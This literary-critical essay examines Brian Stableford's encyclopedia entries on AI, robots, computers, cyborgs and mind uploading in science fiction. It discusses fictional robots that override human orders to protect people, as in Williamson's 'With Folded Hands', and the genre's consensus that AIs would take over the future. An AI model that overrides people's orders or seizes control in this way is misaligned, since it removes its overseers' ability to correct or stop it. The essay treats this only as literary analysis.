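Near the end of the copy, Stableford mentions "I, BEM" by Walt and Leigh Richmond, which reverses the usual fear. In the story, an AI descended from an IBM typewriter worries that new "biologics" will make it redundant. The title puns on IBM and "bug-eyed monster", fans' name for the standard pulp alien. According to Author Wars' page on *I, BEM*, the story appeared in the June 1964 issue of *Analog*. *Analog* was the new name for *Astounding*, and Campbell still edited it.

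Stableford treats the story as an ironic exception. He writes that the "broad consensus" was still "insistent" on one point: "if AIs were to be tolerated at all", they would soon be in charge of the future. Read out of context, this could pass for a forecast by Stableford. The wording of his main claims about machine minds points to other people:

| Claim | Who holds it | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| AI is bound to surpass human intelligence | Campbell | "agenda" |
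| A paradox can break an AI for good | Postwar writers | "notion" |
| AIs will be childlike and need mentors | Postwar writers | "prevailing opinion" |
| Computers must eventually become self-conscious | Unnamed people of the late twentieth century | "idea" |
| The future will soon belong to AIs | Science fiction writers in general | "broad consensus" |
| The Turing test was far too easy | Stableford | None |

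The condition about tolerating AIs may refer to society in the stories, where people who allow AIs to exist will lose the future to them, as the Erewhonians feared. It may also refer to the writers, who could leave AIs out of a story but could not plausibly include them and keep humans in charge. In both readings, the writers are the ones making the prediction.

The safest conclusion is that Stableford reports the consensus in this entry without giving his own forecast. He may have agreed with the consensus, since he does not argue with it and describes stories that depart from it as endangered species, as if they were failing to adapt. But "insistent" is a slightly cool word for a view one shares, and a historian can report that a kind of story is dying out without thinking that it deserves to. His dislike of the Frankenstein complex does not show whether he agreed, because someone who expects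 machines to take over may welcome the prospect.

AIs have not yet taken over from people, though they do much of the work of building their successors. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, discussed this trend in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, the company places itself in a scenario where AI makes development far more efficient but humans still control its direction. Human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company also wants the world to have a way to pause AI development, which is a milder measure than the one Butler's Erewhonian proposed.

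## Robots, computers, cyborgs and posthumans

Robots, computers, cyborgs and posthumans are science fiction's main versions of the ideas that a machine mind needs something to run on and that a human mind might be able to run on something other than a human body. This section draws on articles that Stableford signed in the multi-author Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, not on the 2006 encyclopedia's own entries on these subjects. David Langford signed these articles too, John Clute also signed the one on robots, and the online texts include revisions made after Stableford's death, so no sentence in them is certain to be his.

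### Robots

Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in his play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which artificial workers rise against their manufacturers. His brother Josef suggested the word, from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. Stableford, Langford and Clute, in the entry *Robots* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, take this origin as proof that Čapek meant to comment on slavery, class, race and revolution.

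Čapek's robots are made of organic material, so most writers would now call them androids. The word "robot" soon spread to serving machines of any shape. In science fiction it usually means a manufactured machine that can move about, most often in roughly human form. That definition excludes Čapek's own robots, which gave the machines their name, and the fixed mechanical arms in car factories.

Some early pulp stories portrayed robots as threats, and others portrayed them sympathetically. In Abner J. Gelula's "Automaton" (1931), a robot lusts after its creator's daughter, and in Harl Vincent's "Rex" (1934), one takes over the world. Sympathetic portrayals soon became more common. In Eando Binder's "The Robot Aliens" (1935), people attack machines that have come in peace.

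Isaac Asimov said he invented his laws of robotics in answer to a "Frankenstein complex", a term he introduced in "Little Lost Robot" (1947). Stableford and his co-authors find little evidence of it in the robot stories of about 1940, when Asimov began writing his own. The friendly robots they list from those years support this view, but "Automaton" and "Rex" were then less than ten years old, and Asimov may have been responding to stories he remembered. In the 2006 encyclopedia, Stableford himself complains about fear of any new technology, which is a broader complaint than Asimov's and does not depend on what the magazines printed in 1940.

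The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* gives "Runaround" (1942) as the story in which Asimov first stated all three laws:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the first law.
3. It must protect itself, unless this conflicts with the first two.

The ranking of the laws matters as much as the laws themselves, because it means a robot must refuse an order to hurt someone but obey an order to walk into a furnace. In many of Asimov's plots, a robot's behaviour follows from the laws but still surprises people. In "Liar!" (1941), a mind-reading robot tells people whatever they want to hear, because it counts hurt feelings as harm.

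Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands ..." (1947) takes a similar rule much further. His robots have orders to serve and obey people and guard them from harm, and they keep everyone safe and content, if necessary by permanent sedation or brain surgery. Asimov's first law has the same weakness, because it requires robots to prevent harm without defining harm. It also outranks human orders, so an overprotective robot would ignore an order to stop.

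Stableford and his co-authors connect the darker mood of Williamson's story with the atom bomb. They find conflict between people and machines in most robot stories of the 1950s, then a more relaxed tone as fear of the bomb faded. Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), whose robot hero becomes thoroughly human, helped complete the robot's rehabilitation. They call the homicidal robot "an endangered species" in later fiction, though it flourished in films such as *The Terminator* (1984). The blog copy of "Artificial Intelligence" applies the same metaphor to stories about AIs as mere tools, which slightly strengthens the case that Stableford wrote it.

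All of these are judgments about stories. The article contains no forecast for real robots.

### Computers

Until the 1940s, the word "computer" usually meant a person who did calculations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing*, businesses, governments and research institutions employed many thousands of these people, and the word commonly meant a machine only after electronic computers arrived.

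The English mathematician Charles Babbage (1791–1871) had tried to mechanize the work a century earlier. After finding mistakes in a set of calculations, he reportedly wished that they "had been executed by steam", a remark repeated in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Babbage, Charles*. He designed a Difference Engine to calculate mathematical tables but finished only parts of it, the largest being one ninth of the whole. The Swedes Georg and Edvard Scheutz showed that the design could work in modified form by building three machines based on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of them calculated actuarial tables in London. Babbage also proposed an Analytical Engine, which would have been a general-purpose computer, able to carry out different calculations as its user required.

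Stableford and Langford argue in *Computers* that Babbage's machines failed to inspire nineteenth-century writers. This is a claim about influence, so one Victorian story with a calculating engine would not refute it. William Gibson and Bruce Sterling's novel about the machines, *The Difference Engine*, appeared only in 1990.

In their account, ENIAC, the American wartime project, finally made writers take notice of computers. The British had Colossus breaking German ciphers by early 1944, but they kept it secret for decades, so it could not have had the same effect. Writers who took ENIAC as their model mostly failed to foresee the microprocessor. John Wyndham's *The Outward Urge* (1959) has programs on punched cards in 2044. Howard Fast's "The Martian Shop", from the same year, has a computer in a six-inch cube, but presents it as something no foreseeable human technology could make. The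 Encyclopedia of Science Fiction also points out that writers had long given robots brains that fitted inside a skull, yet inconsistently made separate computers as big as buildings. Neither size was based on engineering, since a robot's brain simply had to fit its head and a separate computer had no such limit.

Stableford and Langford believe that Gibson and his followers later became "significant inspirations to real computer scientists and interface designers". The 2006 encyclopedia set out to study this kind of influence of fiction on science, but Stableford and Langford name no scientist or designer whom Gibson inspired.

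In *Computers in Fiction*, an essay for an encyclopedia of computer science, the critic H. Bruce Franklin (2000) suggests starting much earlier, with Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels* (1726). One of Swift's inventors has a huge "Engine" that is supposed to let "the most ignorant Person" write books on philosophy, poetry, politics, law, mathematics and theology. It is a frame of wooden blocks with all the words of the language pasted on them. Pupils turn handles to shuffle the blocks, look for a few words that happen to make sense together, and dictate them to scribes.

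Swift's engine is a computer only in a loose sense, because it does not calculate and people do all the reading and choosing. Franklin allows for this by including "imagined and feigned devices" and accepting that fictional computers overlap with automata and robots. His starting point still shows a gap in Stableford's history. Stableford and Langford trace the fictional mechanical brain to the mechanical man, and "Artificial Intelligence" likewise begins with automata in human shape. Swift imagined a machine without a body, brain or personality doing a thinker's work more than ten years before Vaucanson exhibited his flute player.

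A history that begins with Swift is also a better introduction to language models. Swift's inventor worked out the proportions of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in books before filling his frame with words. Language models also choose each word to suit the words before it, a step that Swift left to the pupils.

### Cyborgs

Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined "cyborg", short for "cybernetic organism", in "Cyborgs and Space", an article in the September 1960 issue of *Astronautics*. Guinness World Records' *First use of the word "cyborg"* gives the title correctly, but Stableford and Langford give it as "Cyborgs in Space" in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Cyborgs*. Clynes and Kline used the word for an "exogenously extended organizational complex functioning as an integrated homeostatic system unconsciously", meaning that devices added from outside would help to keep the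 body stable without the person having to think about them.

Clynes and Kline proposed using technology, drugs and hypnosis to change astronauts for long space flights. Engineers were planning to take a small piece of Earth's environment along with each astronaut. Clynes and Kline thought this as impractical as fish inventing mobile fishbowls to explore the land, a comparison that Planet Pailly's *Sciency Words* (2018) retells. Space agencies chose the engineers' approach, and astronauts still live in sealed cabins and suits.

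In an early magazine editorial reproduced by Galactic Journey, the writer called the cyborg "something more than human" but added that a philosopher might consider it something less.

Stableford and Langford define a cyborg more loosely than Clynes and Kline did, as any product of "human/machine hybridization". They sort the examples by purpose:

- Medical cyborgs have machine parts that replace or support parts of the body. People with pacemakers already qualify.
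- Functional cyborgs have modifications for a particular task, such as piloting or fighting.
- Adaptive cyborgs have bodies redesigned for an alien environment. In Frederik Pohl's *Man Plus* (1976), surgeons and engineers rebuild a man to live on Mars.

The adaptive type is closest to what Clynes and Kline had in mind. Because their definition is broader, Stableford and Langford can begin well before 1960, with Edgar Allan Poe's "The Man that Was Used Up" (1839), about an impressive soldier who turns out to be almost entirely artificial. They find that early pulp writers preferred an extreme case, a human brain in a mechanical container, and that these brains often became monstrous. Stableford and Langford prefer C. L. Moore's "No Woman Born" (1944) and Algis Budrys's *Who?* (1958), which are about how people can re-establish who they are after losing the face and body that others knew.

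### A human brain in a spaceship

The story of Moore's heroine, a dancer whose mind survives in a metal body, appears in both *Robots* and *Cyborgs*, which shows how easily the labels overlap. The spaceship in Anne McCaffrey's *The Ship Who Sang* (1969) is harder to classify because nothing about its shape suggests a person, yet a woman's living brain controls it as if it were her body.

The ship is a manufactured machine that moves, which satisfies most of the definition of a robot, but engineers did not make the mind that controls it. Origin seems to matter in how Stableford and his colleagues use these words. Jonas, a character in Gene Wolfe's *The Book of the New Sun*, is a machine repaired with human flesh, and they still call him a robot, or an "inverted" cyborg. By the same reasoning, a person repaired with a spaceship is a cyborg rather than a robot. Her living tissue and the machinery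 work as one system, and she is a functional cyborg if the purpose was to provide a pilot.

Whether she is also posthuman depends on how much she has changed. Langford alone signed the *Posthuman* entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, so its definition is not evidence of Stableford's opinion. Langford uses the word for successors of present-day humanity whose form comes from technology rather than natural evolution, and admits that the line is hard to draw. He counts people with extra hands in place of feet as clearly human. A ship who jokes, grieves and sings may be human too if the test is personality, but she is posthuman if the test is a recognizable human body.

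Changing what controls the ship changes the answer:

| What controls the ship | Robot? | Cyborg? | Posthuman? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program with no human past | Yes | No | No |
| A living human brain | No | Yes | Arguably |
| A program copied from a human brain | In body only | No | Yes |

"Cyborg" describes what something is made of, and "posthuman" describes how far it has moved from its human origins, so the same ship can be both. A person with a pacemaker is a cyborg but not posthuman. A mind copied into software is posthuman, but it isn't a cyborg because no living tissue remains.

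### Uploading

In science fiction, to upload a mind is to copy or transfer a personality into conscious software. In "Artificial Intelligence", Stableford describes this as a new kind of "afterlife". According to *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, writers were slow to imagine that technology might provide an afterlife. An early example is Pohl's "The Schematic Man" (1969), whose hero turns himself into a computer program. Langford and Stableford report in the encyclopedia's "Upload" entry that the idea became almost a cliché after Vernor Vinge's *True Names* (1981).

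The main objection to uploading a mind is that the copy is someone else. Suppose a scanner records every detail of Anna's brain without harming her, and a computer starts a program that thinks exactly as she does. The program remembers her childhood and believes it is Anna, but Anna is still sitting in the scanner. If she dies the next day, she does not wake up in the computer, where the program has been running separately since the scan. If the program was not Anna while she was alive, her death cannot turn it into her. A scanner that destroys the brain only hides the problem, because nobody is left to dispute the program's claim to be Anna. Uploading a file likewise makes a copy and leaves the original in place unless someone deletes it.

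The usual reply is that a person is a pattern of information, not a particular piece of tissue. Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, identifies the reduction of the mind to information as a core argument of transhumanism, a movement associated with using technology to overcome human limits. The physicist Frank Tipler, quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Small Town Among the Stars* (2012), wrote that "there is no difference between an emulation and the machine emulated". People also replace much of their bodies' material over a lifetime and are still considered the same people. On this view, Anna and the program both continue the earlier Anna, just as two copies of a novel are both the novel.

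The comparison with a novel also shows what is wrong with the reply. Burning one copy does no harm to the novel, but Anna would be right to object if someone proposed to kill her on the grounds that a copy of her existed. A defender can concede that there are now two people and argue that Anna should care only about having a successor with her memories and aims. That position is consistent, but it gives up the idea of an afterlife, which is supposed to happen to the person who died.

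Tipler went on to predict that no flesh-and-blood human would ever cross interstellar space, because emulated crews could survive accelerations that would crush a human body. Those accelerations would also crush the brain in McCaffrey's ship. The advantage of emulated crews does not depend on Tipler's view of identity, since copies could explore the stars even if the people they came from had stayed at home and died.

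Langford and Stableford call the attractions of a software heaven "obvious, if slightly dubious", and leave open whether information copied from a brain truly represents a person. They mention practical problems in Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), where computing power is scarce and the simulated worlds lack depth. They praise Justina Robson's *Silver Screen* (1999) for "intelligent dissent", because its upload produces a disconcerting mixture of fixed human memories and alien machine thought.

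### Biological and mechanical change

Stableford's own hopes for changing humanity lay in biology. He told an interviewer that he was "somewhat of a propagandist" for biotechnology, and *The Third Millennium* shows that this interest was long-standing. A writer with these hopes might well have treated machine bodies and uploading less generously in a reference book.

The doubts in *Upload* fit this suspicion, but they are weak evidence for it. Langford's initials come before Stableford's, and the problem of identity is serious enough to trouble people with no preference for biology. *Cyborgs* counts against the suspicion. Stableford and Langford admire stories that take life in a mechanical body seriously, and they complain that film and television have often used the cyborg as "a convenient figure of menace". In *Robots*, Stableford and his co-authors note without disapproval that Moore's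 dancer comes to prefer her new condition to the human one.

The choice between biology and machinery is also less clear than it sounds, since Clynes and Kline planned to use drugs as well as devices. Stableford's attack on the Frankenstein complex applies to both biotechnology and machines, because Mary Shelley's Frankenstein made his creature out of flesh and Asimov borrowed the name for a fear of robots. Stafford, who noticed the attack in *Science Fact and Science Fiction*, does not describe it as a special defence of biotechnology. Stableford promoted biotechnology in his fiction and interviews, but there is no good evidence that he favoured it over machines in his reference work.
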